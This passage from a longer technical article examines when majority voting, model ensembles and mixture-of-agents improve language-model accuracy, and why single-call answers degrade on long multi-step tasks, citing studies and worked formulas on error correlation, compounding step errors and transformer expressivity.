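The gains follow the correlation much more closely than they follow the accuracy. Each gain is measured against a single call at the same setting, so a larger gain doesn't always mean a higher final score. On QQP, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 raised the gain from voting to 2.6 points but lowered single-call accuracy by about 5 points. Voting over five calls at 2.0 therefore scored about 63%, less than one call at 0.2. Between models, a larger gain can outweigh lower single-call accuracy. On QNLI, Phi-4-mini at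 temperature 2.0 trailed Llama at 0.2 by 0.86 points with one call but led by 1.04 with five votes.

Liu then chose two high-temperature setups and tested them on 6,144 fresh draws each. Both passed the two-to-one test. On QQP, 2,310 pairs had one right answer and 966 had both wrong. After allowing for sampling error, the method guaranteed gains of at least 0.70 points on QQP and 0.72 on QNLI. A third call on 1,024 of the draws in each setup gave actual gains of 3.2 and 4.7 points. But the QNLI setup also changed the wording of the question at random on every call, and much of what voting corrected there was noise that the setup had added. Three votes reached only 81.2%, while a single call with one plain wording scored 84.3% on the same draws.

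### Many possible wrong answers

A mathematics problem can have hundreds of wrong answers, so the right one can win the vote with only a plurality, meaning more samples than any single wrong answer, rather than more than half. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama and colleagues describe a model that answers 111 with probability 40%, 1 with 25%, 2 with 20% and 702 with 15%. A vote over infinitely many samples always picks 111, so it is always right if 111 is correct, even though q is only 0.4, and always wrong if the correct answer is 1.

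Scattered errors therefore help the vote. In another experiment by Liu, Qwen3-14B answered 496 school mathematics problems nine times each. A single call was right 91.9% of the time. The right answer had more than half the votes on 92.7% of the problems, and a plurality vote was correct on 93.3%. But scattered right answers hurt the vote. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), voting on each action of a web-browsing agent lowered success from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

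Komiyama and colleagues estimated the limit of endless voting for 11 reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters, using at least 80 answers per problem. Six of the models took both AIME 2025, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each:

| Model | AIME 2025, one call | AIME 2025, endless votes | GPQA-Diamond, one call | GPQA-Diamond, endless votes |
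|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 60.0% | 73.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 62.7% | 76.7% | 66.1% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 83.3% | 65.8% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 90.0% | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7% | 80.0% | 67.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% | 90.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% |

Every model gained on both tests, and gained more on AIME. This would be expected if wrong answers scatter more among a thousand possible answers than among four, though the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. GPT-OSS-20B's limit of 90.0% means that its most frequent answer was right on 27 problems. Further voting cannot help on the other three, but the right answer may still appear among the samples, where another selection method could find it. With five samples per problem,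 the same model scored 85.4% by voting, while choosing the right answer whenever it appeared would have scored 91.0%.

Few questions need a very large number of votes. Komiyama and his co-authors sample one answer at a time, estimate after each one the probability that the current leader is the model's most frequent answer, and stop once the evidence passes a set threshold. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap in probability between the two most frequent answers, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of samples. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B needed about three samples on average to match a fixed ten, and about ten to match a fixed hundred. Stopping early saves computation but doesn't raise the accuracy that voting can reach, since the method still looks for the model's most frequent answer.

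### What the early papers found about difficulty

Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting for language models in 2022, drawing 40 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single answer made of the most probable tokens. The researchers suggested that correct lines of reasoning agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do, which is the condition for a plurality vote to work.

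Voting helped less where accuracy was already high or very low. It raised PaLM's accuracy by only 1.8 points on an easier arithmetic set where the model already scored 91.9%. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of UL2-20B, the smallest model tested, from 4.1% to 7.3%. On the task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored zero with or without voting.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used up to 40 samples in *More Agents Is All You Need* and found gains on almost everything they tried. Each "agent" in their main method is another sample from the same model. On GSM8K, Llama2-13B's accuracy rose from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that the larger Llama2-70B scored with a single call. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 73% to 85%.

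They concluded that voting helps more on harder tasks, but that depends on how one measures the gain. On MATH, which is harder than GSM8K, they report that voting raised Llama2-13B's score from 3% to 9%, a relative gain of 200% but only 6 points. On GSM8K, the same model's relative gain was 69%, but its score rose 24 points. All three models they compared gained more points on the easier set. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with small models. Voting raised their score from 74.2% to 80.8% on GSM8K, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% on the much harder AMC competition problems.

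A more careful experiment by Li and colleagues separated three kinds of difficulty. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to multiply pairs of random whole numbers, add up the products and say which of several intervals contained the total. The researchers could vary the size of the numbers, the number of products and the number of intervals independently:

- As the numbers grew from at most 10 to at most 400, the gain from voting first rose and then fell, with the largest gains at 100 and 200.
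- As the number of products grew from one to eight, the gain rose.
- With fewer intervals to choose from, accuracy was higher.

The accuracy curve predicts the first result. When q is close to 1, there are few errors to correct, and when the right answer is no longer the most common one, voting cannot select it. The largest gains come in between. The second result applies only within the tested range, since enough extra steps would make a wrong answer more common than the right one.

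Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on several multiple-choice tests first rose and then fell as they added calls to the vote. They attributed this to the tests mixing easy questions, where the model's most frequent answer is right, with hard questions, where it is wrong. On one hard question from a fact-checking set, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with enough calls the vote always settled on the wrong one. Accuracy still rose and then fell when another model call filtered the answers before the vote.

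For two-option tests with just two levels of difficulty, they also derived the best number of calls. If a share α of the questions has probability p₁ above one half and the rest have p₂ below it, and accuracy rises before it falls, the best number is about

2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

The 60-and-40 example gives 2.6, and the nearest odd number, three, agrees with the table. Liu's later work extended the analysis from two levels of difficulty to any mix. Komiyama and colleagues, using newer models and many more samples, treat falling curves as exceptions to the general rule that voting improves with more samples. The same mathematics allows both rising and falling curves, depending on how often a model's most common answer is wrong.

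### Voting with recent reasoning models

Voting may help the strongest models only a little. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models five times per question on the American law school admission test. Frontier models gave five identical answers on 89% to 97% of the questions, and when they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option all five times. Across 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no correct ones wrong, a gain of 1.7 percentage points. Small models gave five identical answers on 35% to 45% of questions, and voting brought them a net gain of 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, voting corrected 98 answers but made 58 correct ones wrong.

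Reasoning before answering seems to reduce the gain from voting. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared voting with and without reasoning. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help about three times as much without it. According to the paper, reasoning concentrates errors on fewer wrong answers, which makes them harder to outvote. But it also makes errors rarer, so the number of problems that the vote decides shrinks by a factor of 2.7. A smaller gain from voting therefore doesn't mean that the reasoning model is worse.

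These results are compatible with the large AIME gains in *Best-of-∞*, which came from smaller models on problems where their answers still varied. A strong model can still gain from voting if its answers vary on the problems at hand, but the frontier models' answers hardly varied on the law test.

Ideally a program would vote only on questions where voting helps, but these are hard to identify without the correct answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested, and that signals that take little compute could not identify which problems to skip. Giving more weight to confident answers has not solved the problem either. Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by each output's length-adjusted probability and scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain count. In 2026, *Reasoning Concentrates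 Errors* compared seven confidence-weighted methods with plain voting in 280 combinations of method, model and test. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of them did better than plain voting.

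## Does combining different models add more than repeating one?

Voting over one model's samples selects the answer that model gives most often, even if it is wrong. A second model has different parameters, so it may reliably get right what the first reliably gets wrong. Classical ensemble theory therefore favours different members over copies, provided the members are also accurate. Language models vary a great deal in accuracy, and this matters at least as much as their diversity.

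Suppose a strong model is right on 90% of two-option questions, two weaker models are right on 60% each, and all three make errors independently. A majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, well below the strong model alone. The vote differs from the strong model's answer only when both weaker models choose the other option, and at 60% accuracy each, they are usually wrong when they do. The vote matches the strong model's accuracy if the weaker models are each right 75% of the time, and reaches 92.8% if they are each right 80% of the time.

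*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, cited in the first section for its film-review correlations, proves that if models' errors are independent and the program combines their answers in the best possible way, the best panel of k models is the k most accurate ones. Choosing a less accurate but more unusual model can help only because real models' errors are correlated.

### The error floor

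*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* also works out how much error remains when correlated models vote in unlimited numbers. The result assumes two-option questions with both answers equally common, models that all have the same accuracy α (above one half), and an optimal rule for combining their answers. For each question, model j gets a hidden score

Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j,

where U is a normally distributed random number that all the models share and ξ_j is another that belongs to model j alone. U works like the easiness of the question. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold τ, set so that it errs on a share 1 − α of questions, and every pair of models has the same hidden correlation ρ. Statisticians call this kind of joint distribution a Gaussian copula.

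As the number of models grows, the private terms average out. The majority is then wrong whenever the question is hard enough that each model is more likely to fail than succeed, which happens when √ρ U is below τ. The error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is less than x. For models that are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives:

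| Hidden correlation ρ | Error of one model | Error of endlessly many models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 10.5% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 16.6% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 18.7% |

The middle two rows are realistic. Among 12 models answering medical exam questions, hidden correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. (Hidden correlations run higher than ordinary correlations between right and wrong answers, so they don't belong in the variance formula. The 0.90 for film reviews is also a hidden correlation.)

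Choosing models across families gave only a small gain. A selection method that weighed accuracy against shared errors reached 16.3% error with five models from four developers, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, which were mostly from OpenAI. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, had an error of 16.9% in one of the runs, so neither set of five calls did much better than a single call. A method that put more weight on differences between models picked models with accuracies of 66% and 67% early on and levelled off at about 17.3% error.

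The floor may also be too optimistic. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, fitted the same kind of distribution to 67 models on competition mathematics. The fitted distribution predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, but they did so on 5.2%, or 17 of 330. Some problems seem to be too hard for every model, and we can't tell how many from the correlations between pairs of models. If a program can only pick one of its members' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed one minus the share of problems that all its members get wrong.

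### Mixtures against repetition

Strong early evidence for mixing models came from mixture-of-agents, a design in which later calls read earlier answers and write new ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined openly available models this way in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. Their system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. On that benchmark, a GPT-4-based judge compares each response with GPT-4's reference answer, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for response length.

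In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether Mixture-of-Agents performs well because it mixes different models. Their alternative, Self-MoA, keeps the design but draws all the first-round answers from the single best model. In a two-layer version, one model used six answers to write the final response. The score was 59.1% with one answer from each of six models and 65.7% with six answers from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the best of the six. Alone, WizardLM scored 53.1% and the other five scored between 25.4% and 43.9%. Mixing the models therefore improved on WizardLM alone by 6.0 points, about half the 12.6-point gain from repeating WizardLM.

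They then chose three small models with different strengths and tried 13 mixtures of them on general knowledge (MMLU), predicting what code does (CRUX) and mathematics (MATH). The mixtures and Self-MoA again combined six first-round answers, except for the 69.8% on MATH, where the mathematics model's short context limited Self-MoA to three:

| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the task, one call | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
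| Best of the 13 mixtures on that task | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Self-MoA, general model writes the final answer | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Self-MoA, best model for the task writes it | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

Self-MoA, in the last row, scored 3.8 points higher than the best mixture, averaged over the three tasks. On CRUX and MATH, every mixture scored below a single call to the specialist model for that task. Self-MoA's gain on MATH was only 0.2 points, and it disappeared when the general model wrote the final answer.

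The comparison favors Self-MoA because its model is chosen with knowledge of which specialist suits each task. When Li and colleagues pooled the three tasks and made Self-MoA use one model throughout, two mixtures beat it, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Mixing could also help in a sequential version. After combining 30 samples from Qwen2-7B on MMLU, adding answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as accurate, raised the score by around 2%. Adding a model about 5% weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%. But mixing similarly accurate models didn't always beat repeating one. Three answers each from Qwen and Llama scored 70.7%, higher than six from Qwen (69.0%) but lower than six from Llama (71.3%).

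A mixture's final answer also depends on how the last model reacts to what it reads. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, kept that model fixed and changed only the candidate answers it received, on 200 questions that require several facts:

| What the final model reads | Weaker panel | Stronger panel |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One candidate | 45.2% | 55.3% |
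| The same candidate three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Candidates from three different models | 41.5% | 62.0% |

In Kim's experiment, three weaker models made the final model do worse than it did alone. A stronger panel raised its score by 15.5 points, but more than half of that gain came from reading one good answer. The model scored 6.7 points higher with different answers than with one, and 3.3 points higher than with the same answer repeated. The repeated answer was an exact copy rather than a new sample, so the experiment doesn't show how well three new answers from the best model would have worked.

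### When the vote loses to its best member

A plain majority vote is more vulnerable to weak models because it counts every model's answer equally. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, which was lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models scored on their own.

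When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to these shared mistakes, but unequal accuracy matters too. The 15 models averaged about 74.6% accuracy, and the weakest scored 57.7%. The vote scored almost ten points above the models' average but below the best model. The researchers tested only an equal-weight vote, so their conclusion that no unsupervised rule could do better goes further than their evidence.

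At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weaker evidence of unused knowledge than it seems. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Real models don't guess independently, but in a large panel, one can still be right by luck. Chen's results also suggest this. On a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, every model failed on 10 of them.

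It is also hard to tell which model to trust on a given question. In a test with 15 models, picking the best model for each question would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. The best of four automatic selectors achieved about 9% of that gain, which was indistinguishable from zero. One of the selectors was a language model, and it picked the same model every time.

Unequal accuracy can't explain the trading study, *Unanimously Bullish*. From February to November 2026, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each gave daily calls on large US stocks. When all three called the same stock, 97.0% of the results in calm markets were unanimous Buys, as were 95.6% after a fall. The correlation between their errors was 0.96. Setting the variance of three correlated votes equal to that of n independent ones gives

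n = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 3 / 2.92 ≈ 1.03.

Three models were thus worth barely more than one. *Unanimously Bullish* puts the majority's accuracy at 59.9%, whereas independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached 64.9%. The correlation is high mostly because the models all say Buy. When they do, they are right or wrong together, whatever their reasoning. The study covers one market over nine months, so 0.96 is not a general figure for these three models. But the study does show that models from three companies can be almost interchangeable on a task where they share a bias.

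### Where different models do add something

The fairest test gives both methods the same number of answers and uses models of similar accuracy. Chen did this with six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%, comparing three answers from different models with three samples from the best one. Error correlation was 0.42 between models and 0.80 between samples of the same model. The mixed trio scored 2.7 points higher on average, and it scored higher under all 60 ways of splitting the samples. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, its lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. When models were not matched for accuracy, a majority vote of three models scored below the best of the three, by an average of 10 points on a hard test and 2 points on an easier one, across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models.

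Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, report a much larger advantage for difference. They ran votes of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Members of the vote | Fewest agents to match 16 copies | Score at that size | Best score at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
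| One model, different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

A persona is an instruction such as "You are a careful logician". The paper's main claim is that two diverse agents can match sixteen identical ones. With ties broken at random, though, a two-agent vote is only as accurate as its members are on average, so the pair's advantage would have to come from which models and personas were in it. The larger votes are better evidence, but the scores for identical agents are averages over the three models, so they include repeated runs of the weakest. Yang and colleagues therefore show that mixing beats repeating a typical member, while Li and colleagues tested whether it beats the harder baseline of repeating the best one.

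Forecasting is a more favourable setting because a program can average probabilities instead of counting votes. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested agents built by the company FutureSearch on 1,367 questions about late 2025. Each agent researched the questions in a stored copy of the web. Two runs with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.130 each, one with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.141 and one with GPT-5.4 scored 0.152. The mean of all four forecasts scored 0.125.

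The Brier score of an averaged forecast exactly equals the average Brier score of the members minus the variance of their forecasts on each question. The four runs average 0.138, which is worse than Opus alone, and their disagreement lowers the group's score by about 0.013. Gemini and GPT therefore made the members less accurate on average, but the disagreement they added improved the group's score by more than that loss.

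That doesn't show that adding other models helped more than adding runs of Opus would have. Liptay and colleagues give no score for an average of Opus runs alone, but their other data allow a rough estimate. On 200 difficult questions, repeated Opus forecasts had a typical standard deviation of 0.08. Averaging n runs removes a share 1 − 1/n of the variance, so with that spread, two runs would lower the Brier score by 0.08²/2, or about 0.003, and four runs by about 0.005. Four Opus runs would then score about 0.125, the same as the mixture. The full set probably has less spread than the difficult questions, in which case repetition would gain less and more of the mixture's improvement would come from the other models. The published numbers don't show how much of the gain came from repeating a model and how much from combining different ones. The mixture cost less, at about $1.64 per question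 against $2.20 for four Opus runs.

Repeated runs of a research agent can also differ more than repeated answers to a fixed prompt. FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* describes a question about whether Brazil's lower house would pass a stalled environmental bill. One Opus run searched only for bill numbers and procedure and gave a 30% chance of passage. Another found that Brazil was about to host a UN climate summit and gave 35%, and the bill did pass. The second run had evidence the first lacked, so some of what looks like sampling variation was a difference in information.

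In forecasting panels, the independence of a model's errors may matter more than its accuracy. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) fitted weights to 15 models and found that models with more independent errors tended to get higher weights (rank correlation 0.48), while accuracy had almost no relationship to weight (−0.08). With only 15 models, though, a correlation of 0.48 could easily be chance.

### How much accuracy a mixture can afford to lose

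Combining different models helps more than repeating one when the gain from lower correlation outweighs the loss in average accuracy. The beta-distribution model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. If a language model is right 85% of the time and its samples have Chen's correlation of 0.80, a majority vote of three samples is right 85.2% of the time. Three different models with the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.42 reach 87.1%. If the different models average only 83%, their vote reaches 85.2%, so the two-point loss in average accuracy cancels the benefit of combining them.

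This fits most of the results. Li and colleagues' scores rose when they added an equally accurate model and fell when they added one about 5% weaker. In the Colombian test, the average model was 16 points behind the best. Li and colleagues also used about 70 mixtures on each of their three benchmarks to estimate separately how average accuracy and variety affected the final score. An increase of one standard deviation in average accuracy raised the score by 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as the same increase in variety.

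When models differ in accuracy, combining them can still help if they are weighted unequally. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), which draws on 767,520 multiple-choice answers, found that equal weighting suits models that are similarly accurate but make different mistakes. For a pair with a wide gap in accuracy, pooling helped only when one model had between a twelfth and a sixth of the total weight.

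To set weights or repeat the best model, a developer has to know which model is best, and finding out requires questions that resemble the real task and have known answers. A developer without such questions can't count on picking the best model. In the Colombian test, the vote that lost to Gemini 3.1 Pro still beat 11 of the 15 models.

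## Do one-shot answers fail as problems get longer?

A vote can only pick an answer that some call has given, so it needs calls that are right reasonably often. On long problems, they may not be. A problem can be harder because it has more steps, such as adding up 200 numbers instead of 20, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. It can also be harder because one step is difficult, as when a proof depends on an unusual idea, and the model can fail at that step even if the problem is short.

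### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has t steps, the model carries out each step correctly with probability p, and any error spoils the result. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the model gets the first two right with probability p × p, and all t right with probability

p^t

At p = 0.99, the chance of success is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. To find the length H at which success falls to some rate s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

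H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy p | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can hide progress. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step gains only half a percentage point on a test of single steps, but the length of task it can complete half the time goes from 69 steps to 138.

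The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never corrects an error. Long tasks are harder than the formula predicts if accuracy falls as the task goes on, and easier if the model corrects some of its errors.

Early models could be very bad at chains of steps. Codex, a 2021 model for writing code, was tested on problems that combined simple text operations in sequence. Each additional operation divided its success rate by two or three, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026). That corresponds to an accuracy of between a third and a half on each step.

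Voting over complete answers can help only if the problem isn't too long. With 100 steps and a probability of p = 0.99 of getting each step right, 37% of the answers are right, and the right answer can still win a plurality if the wrong ones mostly differ from one another. With 1,000 steps at the same p, a program would need about 23,000 samples on average to get one right answer.

### A running total

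Sinha and colleagues wanted to know why models fail at long tasks. A model might lack the necessary knowledge, choose a bad plan, or make mistakes in carrying out a good one. They designed a task that supplied the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

Each conversation opened with a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers gave the model one word, and the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "alone" is 46 and "brain" is −45, the right answers after those two words are 46 and then 1. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

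All but the two smallest of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its step accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result. Since the model started out nearly perfect, its accuracy must have dropped.

The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong, but accuracy still declined from turn to turn.

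Models looked up numbers almost perfectly over long conversations when that was all they had to do, and they added pairs of numbers almost perfectly too. When they received each number directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

### Errors that breed errors

The decline could have happened because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of those would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

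Even when every earlier answer was right, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They attribute this to training, which teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of the text it reads, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a conversation full of mistakes.

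Making models larger fixed only part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Planted errors did not have this effect on reasoning models. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one.

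Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text plausibly. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Prompting ordinary Gemma models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

Asking models to recheck their totals didn't reliably help either. The Gemma models improved at first, but the rechecking filled their context and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. For models that answered immediately, deleting the older turns worked better. That is easy here because each total depends only on the previous one, but many tasks need information from much earlier.

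This finding matters for workflow design because independent samples can't be affected by one another's mistakes, whereas an agent loop or a chain of revisions keeps earlier mistakes in its context. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. These figures are rough because the researchers had to decide from notes on each run whether an earlier error had led to the later ones.

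### How many steps fit in one call

In a further experiment, the models received many words at once and had to give the total in a single answer. The researchers searched for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model they tested could handle more than six words, including DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion. With reasoning, the limits were:

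| Model (2025) | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the formula, 80% success over 2,176 steps means about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps. A one-shot answer could therefore be very long and still usually be right, provided the model wrote out its working.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether voting could replace reasoning in Gemma3-12B. In each turn, they sampled enough immediate answers to use as many tokens as the model's step-by-step reasoning would have, and kept the most common total. Voting helped only slightly, less than switching to a larger model that also answered immediately and far less than letting the same model reason.

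A vote selects the most common answer, which may explain this result. All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models failed with two words per turn and no reasoning, so the right total was probably seldom the most common answer. The voting test was preliminary and used one fairly small model. Voting does much better on many mathematics problems, but there the samples normally contain reasoning, so the vote adds to it rather than replacing it.

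### Why reasoning adds steps and more samples do not

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, so only the layers run in sequence. A model with 60 layers goes through 60 stages to produce each token, however many steps the problem needs.

Each token the model writes gives it another pass through the stack, and that pass can use what the earlier ones produced. A thousand tokens of reasoning therefore allow a chain of up to 60,000 stages. Drawing 20 separate samples of that length takes 20 times as much computation, but no chain is longer than 60,000 stages. A single thread of 20,000 tokens could have a chain of 1.2 million stages.

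According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all the known results place transformers that answer without written reasoning inside a complexity class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The circuits' gates can take majority votes, and their size can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length.

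Tracking shuffled cups is probably a problem that a fixed number of layers can't solve in a single pass for every number of swaps. Five cups stand in a row, someone swaps pairs of them many times, and the model must work out where each cup ends up. Nobody knows a way to do this in one pass for any number of swaps, but a model that writes down the arrangement after every swap needs only simple steps.

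Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written reasoning adds, depending on how its length grows with the length n of the input:

| Tokens of reasoning | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Only slightly more than without reasoning |
| Proportional to n | Recognize every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check |
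| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a related theorem, that a transformer of fixed depth with T steps of reasoning can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. Proofs of this kind usually have the transformer imitate another machine one step at a time, with the written tokens recording the machine's current state. In the paper's experiments, written reasoning greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring and composing permutations, which is the general form of the cup problem. The improvement was especially large for models with few layers.

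Voting doesn't get around the limit. TC⁰ circuits can already take majority votes, so a vote over immediate answers is still a TC⁰ computation, unless the number of samples grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input.

The theorems assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and that the network stores its numbers with limited precision. If the precision is a fixed number of bits, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* proves an even tighter limit. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume a slightly generalized version of the standard design. The claim that reasoning adds new abilities usually rests on the widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it. However, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* notes that researchers proved some limits for multi-layer transformers in 2024 without such conjectures.

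More importantly, the theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, which training may not find. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they can't explain a failure at a particular short length. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so in principle a transformer could add a long list without writing out intermediate steps. The limit of six words therefore came from the particular models rather than from the theorems.

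Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this, and they repeated the test with a task that researchers believe lies outside TC⁰, multiplying a chain of two-by-two matrices. Without reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices. The theorem cannot explain failure on a chain that short, so this result, too, mostly reflects how well those models calculated without writing out steps.

The theorems therefore limit immediate answers but not single calls in general, since a reasoning model can write thousands of intermediate steps in one call. Passing a draft from one call to the next also adds sequential steps, but in this theory it has no advantage over writing the same number of tokens in one call, as long as they fit.

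### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) disputes that reasoning models can solve long problems, even if reasoning removes the theoretical limit. It tested them on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of N disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The models had to list every move, and their accuracy began to collapse at seven and eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

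Shojaee and colleagues saw this as evidence of a limit on reasoning. Critics objected that the models might have run out of room for such long answers. Shojaee's team replied that the first wrong move came much too early for that. With eight disks it typically came around move 40, and with ten disks within the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

This answers the objection about room well, but the formula also predicts early errors for a model that knows the procedure and occasionally slips. If each move is right with probability 98.3%, half of all attempts contain an error by move 40, and only about 1% get through all 255 moves. Sinha and colleagues interpret the results this way. The models followed the correct procedure for many moves, so they evidently had the right plan and failed to carry it out.

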